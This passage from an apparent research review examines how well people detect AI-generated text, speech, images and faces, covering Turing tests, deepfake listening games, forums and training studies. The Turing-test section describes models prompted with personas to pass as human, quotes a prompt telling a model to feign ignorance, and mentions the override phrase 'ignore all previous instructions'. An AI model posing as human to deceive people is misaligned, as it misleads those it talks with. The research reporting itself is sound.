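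Recipes were easier to judge than news or stories because players could check them for contradictions, such as a step that adds cream when the ingredient list has none, or an instruction to whisk eggs before cracking them. GPT-2 often made such mistakes, but later models make them much less often, so the players' success is weak evidence of how well people would do now.

### "Can Humans Tell?" and its follow-up

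Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, had participants judge separately whether a person or a machine wrote a news item and whether the item was true, two questions that many experiments confuse. Participants answered each question on a slider and used a third to rate how well they knew the topic. The human-written items came from established news outlets and databases of known misinformation. The generated ones came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral. All six models were released in 2024 or earlier, so the results are already out of date despite their recent publication.

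Loth and colleagues found that the ratings for human and generated items overlapped almost completely, with averages that differed by only 0.04 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Average ratings for all six models lay between 0.44 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the differences between models were small enough to be due to chance. They conclude that people cannot tell human-written news from machine-written news.

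The design is too lopsided to support such a firm conclusion. About 98% of the items were generated, because Loth and colleagues mainly wanted to compare models. If people judged items in the same proportion, only about 46 of the 2,318 judgements concerned human writing. With a sample that small, the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.33 standard deviations. At the upper end, an unbiased reader would score about 57% on a balanced test, close to what Clark's readers scored with GPT-2.

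Loth and colleagues also give conflicting counts. They report 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, or about two each, but write that everyone judged at least five items and that the median was twelve.

Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 items and declined after about 30, which Loth and colleagues attribute to fatigue. But three quarters of the participants judged no more than 22 items, so the decline comes from the minority who continued, and they may have differed from the rest from the start. The same team's *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), which collected 2,438 judgements from 504 people on the same website, found a decline only in accuracy about whether an item was true. That fell from 71% in the first ten items to 61% in items 21 to 30, while accuracy about who wrote the item stayed near 56%.

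The two papers also differ on who does well. In *Can Humans Tell?*, people who said they were familiar with fake news were better at judging who wrote an item, with a correlation of 0.35. In the follow-up, the correlation between familiarity and accuracy was below 0.12, though people familiar with fake news were somewhat more inclined to answer "machine". When nearly every item is generated, people who tend to answer "machine" score high without any skill, and the first paper may have measured this tendency.

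Readers in the follow-up recognised 58.6% of the false generated items but only 44.6% of the true ones, possibly because they took falsehood as a sign of machine writing. They were right 56.4% of the time when they spent more than 34 seconds on an item and 47.8% of the time when they answered faster. The rates for slower and faster answers average about 52%, which does not match the overall detection rate of 58.4% that Loth and colleagues report for AI content, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

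### Essays, reviews and manuscripts

Researchers have run many smaller tests on particular kinds of writing. The table lists six from 2025 and 2026 that Ramos collected.

| Text | Readers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stories in Hungarian | 576 adults | 66% |
| Excerpts in the style of German theses | 63 university lecturers | 57% of generated texts, 64% of human ones |
| Personal statements for medical school | 17 admissions readers | 56% |
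| Full-length manuscripts on oral surgery | 20 surgeons | 54% |
| Restaurant reviews | 151 consumers | 53.2% |
| School essays | 60 trainee teachers | 49.9% |

Professional knowledge of a subject seems to help little. The German lecturers' two figures give a d' of about 0.5, similar to what viewers achieved on some recent generated video. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), peer reviewers in human–computer interaction did not do significantly better than chance at identifying who had written abstracts. Knowledge of how chatbots write may matter more. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports that people who use chatbots daily for their own writing identify generated non-fiction well.

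The highest score comes from a test in Hungarian. Language models are usually trained on far less Hungarian than English, so they may write it less naturally, as the speech generator in the survey by Frank and colleagues sounded worse in German. Most experiments on text use English, so their results may overstate how well machines pass for human in smaller languages.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes an experiment in which readers told AI-generated poems from human ones with 46.6% accuracy and rated the generated poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Readers who assume the better poem is the human one will therefore be wrong more often than right.

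### Length, editing and doubtful human texts

People identify generated text better in longer passages, according to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on language models. This is expected, because each sentence gives the reader another chance to notice something. Suppose one sentence gives a reader a d' of 0.2, enough for 54% accuracy. If every sentence provided independent evidence, d' would grow with the square root of the number of sentences, reaching 0.63 (62% accuracy) after ten sentences and 2.0 (84%) after a hundred. The sentences of one text resemble each other, so the actual gain is smaller.

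Brown and colleagues found no such benefit when they repeated their test with GPT-3 articles of about 500 words; accuracy was again 52%. But if readers can detect almost nothing in 200 words, accuracy should rise by only about one point at 500 words by the calculation above, which is far too small a change to show up with 80 readers. The surgeons read manuscripts of about 2,500 words and still scored only 54%. A longer text gives readers more of any evidence they can use, but it doesn't help those who look at the wrong features.

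Editing creates a different problem, because it can leave no single correct answer to whether a person or a machine wrote a text. A student may draft an essay and have a chatbot polish every sentence, or have the chatbot draft it and then rewrite half. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) raises this difficulty in its subtitle, *What Exactly Is LLM-Generated Text?* Experimenters mostly avoid it by using purely human and purely generated texts, or texts that switch once from one to the other, as in the game by Dugan and colleagues. The scores from these experiments therefore don't apply to the mixed texts that many people now write. Partly altered photographs raise the same question, but changing a sentence takes no special skill.

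Some of the texts labeled human in a test may be AI-generated. Dugan and colleagues avoided this problem because their news articles dated from 1987 to 2007 and their presidential speeches from 1789 to 2015. A researcher who collects reviews or essays today cannot be sure that the writers didn't use a chatbot. In a test with equal numbers of human and generated texts, readers who catch 70% of the generated texts and wrongly flag 30% of the human ones have an accuracy of 70%. If a fifth of the texts labeled human were actually generated, the same readers would flag 38% of that group, and their measured accuracy would fall to 66%. As more people write with AI, scores could decline in this way even if readers and generators stayed the same.

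### Turing tests

In conversation, a suspicious person can ask for more evidence. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known conversational test in 1950. In his version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. The psychologists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run several rounds of such tests with successive language models.

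Jones and Bergen began with a simpler format, in which the interrogator talks to one partner for up to five minutes and then judges whether it is a person. This is a single-item test, whereas Turing's original is paired. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) analyses 4,730 games that volunteers played on a public website. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports on 500 paid participants who each played one game. A later version of that paper, by Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), adds a round with students. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) uses Turing's format with 126 students and 158 paid participants, and repeats it with 205 others in 15-minute games.

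Every round except the student one also reports results for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check whether interrogators could catch an obvious machine. In the table, "persona" means the model was instructed to play a particular character. The d' values are calculated from the percentages beside them, with the machine as the target. A negative value means interrogators judged the machine to be human more often than they did the actual people.

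| Round | System | Taken for human | Real people taken for human | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, one partner | GPT-4, best prompt | 49.7% | 66% | 0.42 |
| | GPT-3.5, best prompt | 20% | 66% | 1.25 |
| | ELIZA | 22% | 66% | 1.18 |
| 2024, one partner | GPT-4, persona | 54% | 67% | 0.34 |
| | GPT-3.5, persona | 50% | 67% | 0.44 |
| | ELIZA | 22% | 67% | 1.21 |
| 2025, one partner | GPT-4o, persona | 77% | 71% | −0.19 |
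| 2026, two partners, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | 27% | −0.87 |
| | Llama 3.1, persona | 56% | 44% | −0.21 |
| | GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | 64% | 0.51 |
| | Llama 3.1, no persona | 38% | 62% | 0.43 |
| | GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | 79% | 1.14 |
| | ELIZA | 23% | 77% | 1.04 |
| 2026, two partners, 15 minutes | GPT-5, persona | 59% | 41% | −0.32 |
| | Llama 3.1, persona | 56% | 44% | −0.21 |
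| | ELIZA | 17% | 83% | 1.35 |

In a 2024 study by Jones and Bergen, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time, a significant difference. They could tell the two apart slightly, and would have been right about 57% of the time in a balanced test. Jones and Bergen nevertheless concluded that people were no better than chance at identifying GPT-4, because 54% is close to 50%. The three-way format avoids this problem because exactly one partner is human, which makes 50% the chance level. Interrogators failed this stricter test against GPT-4.5, choosing it over the real person in almost three out of four games.

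#### The effect of the persona

GPT-4.5 passed for human twice as often with a persona as without one. Even without the persona, the model was told that it was taking part in a Turing test and had to seem human. The persona prompt, which *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) reprints, describes a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and doesn't try very hard to be convincing. It also includes the instruction "You do not have expansive world knowledge, and don't pretend to." In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so.

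Jones and Bergen found their prompts by trial. In 2023, GPT-4's success rate ranged from 6% to 49.7% depending on the prompt, and before the 2026 experiments they tested five prompts with seven models and kept the best. The scores therefore reflect what someone who wants to deceive can achieve with some preparation. A model with ordinary instructions would do much worse.

Differences between the rounds are a poor measure of progress in the models because the test conditions also changed. In 2023, GPT-3.5 passed for human in 14% of 28 games with the prompt that worked best for GPT-4. A year later it passed in 50% with an adapted version of that prompt, but OpenAI had since updated the model, and the interrogators had changed from volunteers who could play repeatedly to paid participants who played once. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 77% in the 2025 round to 21% in the 2026 round, where it had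 no persona and was tested directly against a person.

The persona may also explain why GPT-4.5 beat real people. Interrogators compare each partner with their own idea of how a person writes, and a polite, well-informed human may fit that idea badly. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

#### What interrogators ask

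In the five-minute games of 2026, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective approaches. Models can draw on a great deal of writing about love or the feeling of wind on the face. In 2024, however, such questions were associated with 75% accuracy. The questions were not assigned at random, so the differences in accuracy may reflect skilful interrogators' preference for certain ones.

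Lack of knowledge had become evidence that a partner was human, and interrogators who relied on it were right more often than most. This cue stops working once someone prompts the model to feign ignorance, which the persona prompt already does in part.

Students did better than paid participants with every system, perhaps because they could ask a fellow student about campus slang or lunch spots. Even so, they chose wrongly in 69% of their games against GPT-4.5 with a persona.

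Longer conversations may help people detect AI, but the evidence is inconclusive. Among paid participants, Llama 3.1 passed for human in 65% of 5-minute games and 56% of 15-minute games, a difference that could be due to chance. Including students lowers the 5-minute figure to 56%, the same as in the longer games, which had no students. GPT-4.5 passed in 73% of the shorter games and GPT-5 in 59% of the longer ones, but that drop could reflect the change of model, which was necessary because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

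In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), people judged transcripts of earlier Turing tests and couldn't ask questions of their own. They judged GPT-4 to be more human than the human partners. Reading other people's exchanges is closer to how many people encounter chatbots online than questioning a chatbot directly.

#### Imitating someone the interrogator knows

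A fraudster who poses as a victim's friend in writing has to sound like that friend, not just like a human. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used ten years of one co-author's messages to build a system that imitated that person. Friends and colleagues chatted with two partners at once for up to ten minutes, then chose the one they thought was the real person. They picked the real person over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system competed instead against a human friend imitating the co-author, they picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds.

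Neither result differs reliably from chance. The first is consistent with a true success rate of 43% to 82% for the interrogators, and the second with a rate of 40% to 89% for the system. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which AI imitations of one volunteer did far better with strangers than with acquaintances.

The rules made the task harder than it has to be in real life. Players had to discuss a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could lose their prize for asking unrelated personal questions. Outside the experiment, a friend could ask about last year's birthday present, though a system with ten years of messages might find the answer.

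## The same test repeated over the years

Jones and Bergen changed their Turing test from one round to the next. To measure changes in unaided detection, a researcher would ideally repeat the same test years later and keep everything else the same. The closest example so far is an online listening game that Nicolas Müller and his colleagues at Fraunhofer AISEC, a German computer security institute, ran in 2021 and again in 2025 and 2026.

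### The listening game

In each round of the game, players hear one clip of English speech. They can listen as often as they like before answering "real" or "fake", and then see the right answer and a detection program's verdict. They can stop whenever they want. *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021) used clips from ASVspoof 2019, a collection built for a contest in detecting fake speech. The collection contained fakes from 13 systems, which either turn text into speech or convert one person's speech into another's voice. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) kept the interface and procedure but used fakes from 138 systems, including commercial services such as ElevenLabs.

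| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 472 | 1,768 |
| Rounds played | 14,912 | 35,532 |
| Speech systems | 13 | 138 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.8% | 68.7% |
| Accuracy on fake clips (hit rate) | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Accuracy on real clips | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| False alarm rate | 27.3% | 35.9% |
| d' | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| c | 0.00 | −0.10 |

Müller and Choong call the change a "skepticism shift". In their view, players are no worse at hearing the flaws in fake speech but have become more inclined to distrust real speech. However, greater distrust alone would have raised the score on fakes, which held steady. If sensitivity (d') had stayed at 1.21 while the false alarm rate rose to 35.9%, players would have caught about 80% of the fakes, rather than the 71.2% they did catch.

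Lower sensitivity alone doesn't explain the scores either. If d' had fallen to 0.92 and c had stayed at zero, players would have been right about 68% of the time on both kinds of clip. So about 5 of the 8.6 points they lost on real clips come from lower sensitivity, and the other 3.6 from a greater readiness to answer "fake". On fake clips the two changes nearly cancelled out, so that score hardly moved.

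Players in 2026 were less able than those in 2021 to tell the real clips they heard from the fake ones, and only their greater suspicion kept the hit rate up. Better fakes lower d' even if nobody's hearing has become worse, so Müller and Choong may be right that players would notice as many flaws in a given clip as they did in 2021.

### Results by type of generator

Müller and Choong sorted the 138 systems into ten groups. Clips from all the systems appeared among the same real clips, so the hit rates convert directly to d'. The table gives the five groups whose scores Müller and Choong discuss.

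| Kind of system | Hit rate | d' |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial services, such as ElevenLabs | 61.3% | 0.65 |
| Language models that predict speech piece by piece, such as VALL-E and Bark | 65.9% | 0.77 |
| Older sequence-to-sequence systems, such as Tacotron 2 | 75.4% | 1.05 |
| Flow-matching systems, which turn noise into speech, such as F5-TTS | 76.8% | 1.09 |
| Systems from the ASVspoof 5 contest | 85.9% | 1.44 |

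The commercial services were the hardest to detect and are among the easiest for a fraudster to use. Müller works for one of them, Resemble AI, as well as for Fraunhofer. Players caught flow-matching systems about as often as much older sequence-to-sequence ones, so newer designs were not always harder to detect.

Players caught 65.4% of the fakes from the first two groups combined and 74.9% of the rest, so the overall hit rate of 71.2% depends on how many older systems the organisers included. With only the fakes from the first two groups, d' would have been about 0.76 instead of 0.92.

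Some systems were already this hard to detect in 2021. Players that year caught about 50% to 60% of the fakes from two advanced systems, one built on Tacotron 2 and the other on WaveNet. Combined with that year's false alarm rate, those figures give a d' between 0.60 and 0.86, a range that includes the 2026 result for commercial services. Players caught more than 95% of the fakes from three other, crude systems in the 2021 game. Between 2021 and 2026, the difficulty of detecting the best fakes by ear may have changed less than the number of people who could make them.

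### Differences between the two rounds

The two periods had the same rules but different recordings and players. In *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes (2026)*, a summary on the game's website, Müller and Choong nonetheless write that the periods can be compared "head-to-head".

The most serious difference is in the real clips, because the main finding is about them. In 2021 they all came from ASVspoof 2019, while in 2026 they came from ASVspoof 5 and two other collections, including *In-the-Wild*, for which Müller, Czempin and colleagues gathered recordings of 58 celebrities and politicians from online videos. Players may suspect a politician's voice more readily than a stranger's, and the compression of online video can make a real voice sound artificial. But listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues found real clips with background noise especially easy to recognise. The new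 recordings could therefore have made real clips either harder or easier to recognise. Müller and Choong have released every answer along with the source of each clip, so other researchers can check whether one collection accounts for the drop.

The proportion of fakes may also have changed. Müller and Choong describe a game that plays a real clip half of the time, but in 2026 about 65% of the clips must have been fake for accuracies of 71.2% on fakes and 64.1% on real clips to average 68.7%. The two accuracies for 2021 are too close together to work out the proportion. If half the clips were fake that year, as the game's rules specify, players in 2026 had a good reason to answer "fake" more often, because they saw the right answer after every clip and could notice that most were fake. Some or all of the shift in criterion could then be a response to the game rather than a distrust that players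 brought with them.

The hit rate depends partly on which fakes the game shows. To avoid showing too many obvious fakes, the game gives each system a weight of 1 − a/(1 + ε), where a is the share of its fakes that players have caught so far and ε is a small constant, 0.03 in 2021. A system caught half of the time has a weight of 0.51, and one caught 99% of the time has a weight of 0.04, so clips from the first come up about 13 times as often.

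This weighting lowers the hit rate more when the systems differ more in difficulty. Suppose players catch 95% of the fakes from half of the systems and 55% of those from the other half. Their hit rate would be 75% with an even mix, but it is 61% in the weighted game. If they caught 75% of the fakes from every system, the weights would be equal and the hit rate in the game would also be 75%. In 2021 players' success ranged from about 50% on the hardest systems to more than 99% on the easiest, so the weighting probably lowered the score considerably. If the 138 later systems were more alike in difficulty, the weighting lowered the 2026 score by less, and the hit rate would have fallen with an even mix even though it stayed nearly constant in the game.

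The accuracy of the detection programs cannot show whether the clips became harder, because Müller and Choong used a different program in 2026. They report that accuracy barely changed, from 95.5% to 94.5%. In 2021, Müller and colleagues also reported accuracy of about 95% for a program that had learned to exploit stretches of silence in the recordings. Without that shortcut, software did about as well as people.

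The players volunteered for a game about fake speech. In 2021, 57% of them rated their computer skills at four or five out of five. Detection declined with age that year, and native English speakers had an advantage, but Müller and Choong found neither pattern in 2026. The two tests probably attracted different kinds of people, although some may have taken part in both. The reported size of the first group also differs between versions of the paper. The workshop version (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2022) covered 410 players and 13,229 rounds.

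Players also had less practice in the second game, completing an average of 20 rounds compared with 32 in the first. The 2021 analysis included only people who had played at least ten rounds, while the 2026 analysis lowered the minimum to five. Accuracy rose with practice in both, so including more beginners lowers the later score. The lower minimum could also affect the criterion, because Kamali and colleagues found in their image test that visitors' bias towards one answer shrank after only a few pictures.

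Beginners did about equally well in both years. Players in 2021 scored 67% in their first ten rounds and levelled off at 80%, while players in 2026 scored 67% in their first five and about 71% after fifteen. The 2021 figures cover only people who played at least twenty rounds, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the gap between the years comes mainly from experienced players.

### A year on r/RealOrAI

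On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, people post pictures, videos and sound clips and ask others whether they are real. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, followed the forum from May 2025, when the moderators introduced a scoring program, to April 2026. Some posters already know the answer and want to test the others. They send the answer privately to the program, which reveals it twelve hours later with a score for how strongly the commenters leaned towards "AI". Elmas counted a score above one half as a verdict of "AI".

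The community was correct on 72.3% of the 285 posts that had both an answer and a score. Calling every post real would have been correct on about 58%. Together, the commenters identified 95 of the 119 generated posts (79.8%) and mistook 55 of the 166 real ones (33.1%) for AI, which gives a d' of about 1.27 and a c of −0.20. They judged 150 posts to be generated when only 119 were.

These figures describe a group, so they are not comparable with the scores of single listeners in the game. Individual comments that gave a reason for their verdict were right 66% of the time. Commenters can also look for the source, so the figures do not measure purely unaided detection. Only 3.9% of the comments with reasons mentioned looking for the source, but one commenter who finds the original photograph can change the verdict of a whole discussion.

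Over the year, the community became more inclined to call posts AI, whether they were real or generated. The odds that it would mistake a real post for AI rose by about 16% a month (0.15 in log-odds, p = 0.007), or about fivefold over eleven months. The odds that it would recognise a generated post rose by about 14% a month (0.13 in log-odds), though this trend narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

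The overall decline in accuracy was not significant (p = 0.22). Elmas says in the introduction that accuracy declined over the period, but later writes that it held steady. If the year's averages apply to the middle of the eleven months, the slopes give approximate rates for the beginning and end.

| | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 66% | 89% |
| False alarm rate | 18% | 53% |
| d' | 1.33 | 1.15 |
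| c | 0.26 | −0.65 |

On these estimates, the criterion changed a lot while sensitivity hardly changed. The forum therefore fits Müller and Choong's idea of a shift towards scepticism better than their own game does. But with only 285 posts over a year, or about 25 a month, the size of the shift is very uncertain. The data are compatible with a rise in the false alarm rate from 28% to 38%, and also with a rise from 11% to 67%.

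The cause is uncertain as well. Elmas suggests that people expect more AI because there is more of it online, but also lists other possible causes: better generators, changing customs on the forum and a changing mix of posts. The mix of posts is especially hard to rule out because people choose what to submit. Someone who wants to fool experienced commenters with a real photograph will look for one that seems artificial, and may get better at finding them over the year. Only 37% of those who set a challenge sent in the answer, and they may have been the ones most confident in their choice. Commenters can also read earlier replies, so a few suspicious regulars may influence everyone else.

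### When suspicion is reasonable

Greater suspicion would be sensible if generated items really had become more common. Suppose a viewer has a d' of 1 and wants to be right as often as possible. If one item in ten is generated, the viewer does best to accept almost everything as real, mislabeling about 0.3% of real items and catching fewer than 5% of generated ones. If half of the items are generated, the viewer does best to put the criterion at the midpoint, catching 69% of generated items but mislabeling 31% of real ones. The viewer would then mislabel real items about ninety times as often, with no change in the ability to tell the two apart.

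By that argument, a rising false alarm rate is a poor measure of unreasonable distrust unless the researcher also knows how common generated items were. The argument doesn't justify the verdicts on r/RealOrAI, where most of the posts with known answers were real. In a courtroom or a newsroom, where most recordings may still be genuine, a listener who is as suspicious as the players of an online game will reject many real ones. Müller and Choong worry about this loss of trust and recommend that campaigns about deepfakes warn people against too much suspicion as well as too little.

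Knowledge of the subject may protect people from some of these errors. On r/RealOrAI, 53.1% of comments that gave reasons concluded that the item was AI, compared with 34.9% of those whose writers claimed expertise in what it showed, such as nurses discussing a hospital monitor or horse owners discussing how a horse moves. A real scene can look wrong to someone who doesn't know that such things happen. Elmas did not report how often these commenters were right, so the difference shows only that they were less likely to call an item AI.

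### Quizzes and consumer surveys

A public quiz that stays online for years could provide a long series of results, but only if its makers keep some of the same items. Matthew Groh's team has come close to producing one. According to Northwestern University's *Detect Fakes. AI-generated or Real?*, the research behind its quiz site began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019. Since then the team has moved from face-swapped videos to political speeches and then to still images, so each experiment is a new test.

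The image experiment offers a baseline for a repeat. Among visitors who judged at least ten images, 34% got nine or ten of their first ten right, compared with about 1% expected from guessing. If the team showed the same images to new visitors in a few years, a change in that figure would help show whether people's ability had changed, because the figure does not depend on how long people continue after the tenth image.

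Conjointly, a market research company, has tested three times whether Americans can tell AI-generated images from photographs. *Can consumers distinguish between real and AI images in 2025?* (Lee, 2025) reports that accuracy on photographs fell from 57% in June 2023 to 51% in October 2024 and 49% in September 2025. Accuracy on generated images fell from 56% to 48%, then rose to 52%. Lee describes the pictures and the sample only for 2025, when 301 adults judged six photographs and six images from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the three rounds do not establish a trend.

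In 2025, accuracy varied widely between pictures, ranging from 31% to 69% on the photographs and from 35% to 74% on the generated images. Two thirds of respondents thought a photograph of the lakeside town of Varenna was AI-generated, perhaps because it was so picturesque. With so much variation, accuracy could easily differ by nine points between two sets of six photographs drawn from the same pool. A change of pictures alone could therefore have produced the fall from 57% to 49%, even with thousands of respondents.

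Lee also reports that 9% of respondents correctly identified at least 70% of the images in 2025, compared with 25% in 2023. With twelve images, reaching 70% required at least nine correct answers, and about 7% of people would get that many by guessing. The 2025 respondents therefore did close to what guessing would produce on those pictures.

Microsoft surveys about 15,000 people in fifteen countries every year about their safety online. In the summer of 2024 it added a test with nine pictures, and respondents were right only 38% of the time (Microsoft, *Global Online Safety Survey*, 2025). The pictures came from the Real or Not Quiz (Microsoft, *Safer Internet Day 2025*, 2025). Roca and colleagues found that visitors to the full quiz were right 62% of the time, so the nine pictures must have been unusually misleading, unless the two groups differed enormously.

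Accuracy averaged 35% on the five generated pictures and 42% on the four real ones. If everyone who was wrong gave the opposite answer, respondents called the real pictures AI more often than the generated ones, and d' was about −0.6. People have no general tendency to get such questions backwards, so this score mostly reflects which nine pictures were chosen. A later survey with nine different pictures could produce a much higher score even if people had learned nothing.

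### Falling confidence

The Microsoft survey gives a more useful comparison of how people rate their own ability. In 2024, before taking the picture test, 46% agreed at least a little that they could tell real images from generated ones. *Building a safer digital future, together* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that in the next survey, conducted in the summer of 2025, 25% believed they could identify deepfakes. A 21-point drop between samples of that size is far too large to be chance, although a change in the question's wording could have contributed.

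News reports have mistaken this loss of confidence for a loss of ability. Ynetnews' *Microsoft report warns teens struggle to spot deepfakes as AI use rises* reported that only 25% of teenagers correctly identified deepfakes, down from 46% a year earlier. Both percentages are confidence figures. The 46% was for all respondents in 2024, whose accuracy in the picture test that year was 38%.

A survey by Malwarebytes, a company that sells security software, has also been described in two different ways. Help Net Security's *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated* (2026) reports that the share of adults who say they cannot tell real from AI-generated content rose from 66% in 2025 to 85% in 2026. Malwarebytes's own report (2026) gives the same percentages for people who find it hard to tell scams from the real thing. A scam can be an email that a person wrote, and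 people who find it hard to spot scams may still be able to do so.

Falling confidence could make people more realistic about their ability. In 2024, nearly half of Microsoft's respondents thought they could spot generated images, but after seeing nine difficult ones, 73% said it was hard. The people Xue and colleagues tested on video in November 2025 predicted their average score almost exactly. Low confidence doesn't necessarily lead to false alarms, because someone who feels unable to judge a recording may believe it as easily as doubt it. The surveys show that people trust their own judgement less, but only tests with real items can show whether they also trust real media less.

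## Whether training and experience help people keep up

Falling confidence would matter less if people could learn to detect generated media as fast as generators improve. Researchers have looked for people with a natural talent for detection, taught short courses to others, and tested readers who often use chatbots. Some of the gains they found come from a change in how readily people call something fake, rather than from a better ability to tell fake from real.

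### Super-recognisers and the average face

*Too good to be true* (Dunn, White and colleagues, 2026) tested whether super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, are also good at detecting generated ones. The 125 participants, 36 of them super-recognisers, judged 200 faces. Half were photographs and half were generated, and Dunn's team had screened out obvious visual flaws. Super-recognisers were right 57.3% of the time and the other participants 50.7%. For viewers with no bias, those scores correspond to a d' of about 0.37 and 0.04.

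Dolan (2026), in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, describes the other 89 participants as highly motivated, with above-average skill with faces. Super-recognisers beat a more typical sample by 15%. If that means percentage points, the typical sample scored about 42%, so its members mistook generated faces for real ones more often than they would have by guessing.

Dunn and colleagues explain the advantage with face-space, a kind of map on which similar faces lie close together and the average face lies at the centre. They ran the pictures through neural networks built to recognise people and found that the generated faces lay closer to the centre than the real ones. According to Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science*, a generator composes a new face from patterns that many faces in its training data share. It therefore tends to produce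 typical proportions and leave out the oddities that make a real face memorable.

Averageness is a clue that a face was generated, but most people misread it because average faces look familiar and they take familiarity as a sign that a face is real. Super-recognisers were more likely to call a face generated if it was close to average, while the other participants showed no such pattern.

Dolan reports that combining answers from eight super-recognisers raised accuracy considerably, but combining answers from eight of the others did not help. This is because a majority vote adds little when each person is barely better than chance. If eight people are each right 57.3% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote with ties settled at random is right about 66% of the time. If each is right 50.7% of the time, the vote is right only 51.5% of the time.

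Abilities other than face memory also matter. Some of the other participants did better than some super-recognisers, and *Domain-General Object Recognition Predicts Human Ability to Tell Real From AI-Generated Faces* (Chow and McGugin, 2026) found that a general ability to recognise objects also predicts success. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Australian National University, 2026) cites the super-recognisers' limited success to suggest that the skill is not easy to train. But nobody had trained them for this task, so their scores are weak evidence about what training could achieve.

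### A five-minute lesson on flaws

In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025), Gray, Davis and colleagues at the universities of Reading, Greenwich, Leeds and Lincoln trained super-recognisers with a lesson they wrote, which takes about five minutes. Learners first see six generated faces with the flaws pointed out, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. They then judge ten faces, see the right answer after each, and look at the six examples again. The faces came from StyleGAN3, the 2021 successor to StyleGAN2.

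Different people took the test with and without the lesson. The table shows results for single faces, with paid online participants as the comparison group.

| | Hit rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers, no lesson | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Super-recognisers, lesson | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| Paid participants, no lesson | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Paid participants, lesson | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |

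The lesson was associated with hit rates 20 to 23 points higher, but roughly half of that difference came from the criterion. People without the lesson leaned towards answering "real", and removing that bias alone would have raised their hit rates by about 12 or 13 points. The rest came from better sensitivity, meaning a better ability to tell AI-generated media from real.

A second experiment with new participants used a paired test, which removes this bias, and confirmed that the lesson improved sensitivity. Super-recognisers scored 54% without the lesson and 64% with it. Paid participants scored 42% and 48%, so the lesson raised their accuracy from below chance to roughly chance (50%).

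Both groups gained about equally from the lesson, which suggests that super-recognisers had not already been relying on the flaws it described. People who had taken the lesson also spent about twice as long on each single face. Among the trained paid participants, those who took longer tended to do better, so some of the benefit may come from looking more carefully.

Other lessons on flaws have had mixed results. Bray and colleagues gave some groups written advice in a test of StyleGAN2 faces and found no significant benefit. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) report that two kinds of lesson tested by Chen and colleagues raised accuracy on generated faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5. They say *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues,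 2025) found the same trade-off. Overall, the lessons in Chen's experiment made people better at telling generated faces from real ones, but people also mistook more real faces for generated ones.

### Training overall impressions

Two newer courses teach people to judge the whole face. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) trained 45 people on StyleGAN3 faces. *People can learn to spot AI faces*, by Dawel, Mah and colleagues, explains the method. Participants rated about 100 faces for distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. The experimenters told them which faces were generated but left them to discover that generated faces tend to be more symmetrical and less expressive.

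In one test, participants picked the generated face out of three they had not seen before. After training, average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, where chance is 33%, and everyone improved. As in a paired test, participants had to pick one face each time, so becoming more suspicious could not have raised their scores. They had become better at telling generated faces from real ones. Under the usual assumptions, d', a measure of this ability, rose from about 0.23 to 1.65. For an unbiased viewer judging one face at a time, that would raise accuracy from about 55% to 80%, which is a large gain but not a doubling.

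Dawel and colleagues ruled out practice as the explanation for the improvement with a control study in which people took the test twice. Participants' confidence began to match their accuracy only after training. A Canadian laboratory repeated the training with new participants, and MacLaurin, in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, reports a rise of nearly 30 per cent in less than an hour. It is uncertain whether the six ratings were essential, since people might have learned as much from seeing 100 labeled faces without rating them.

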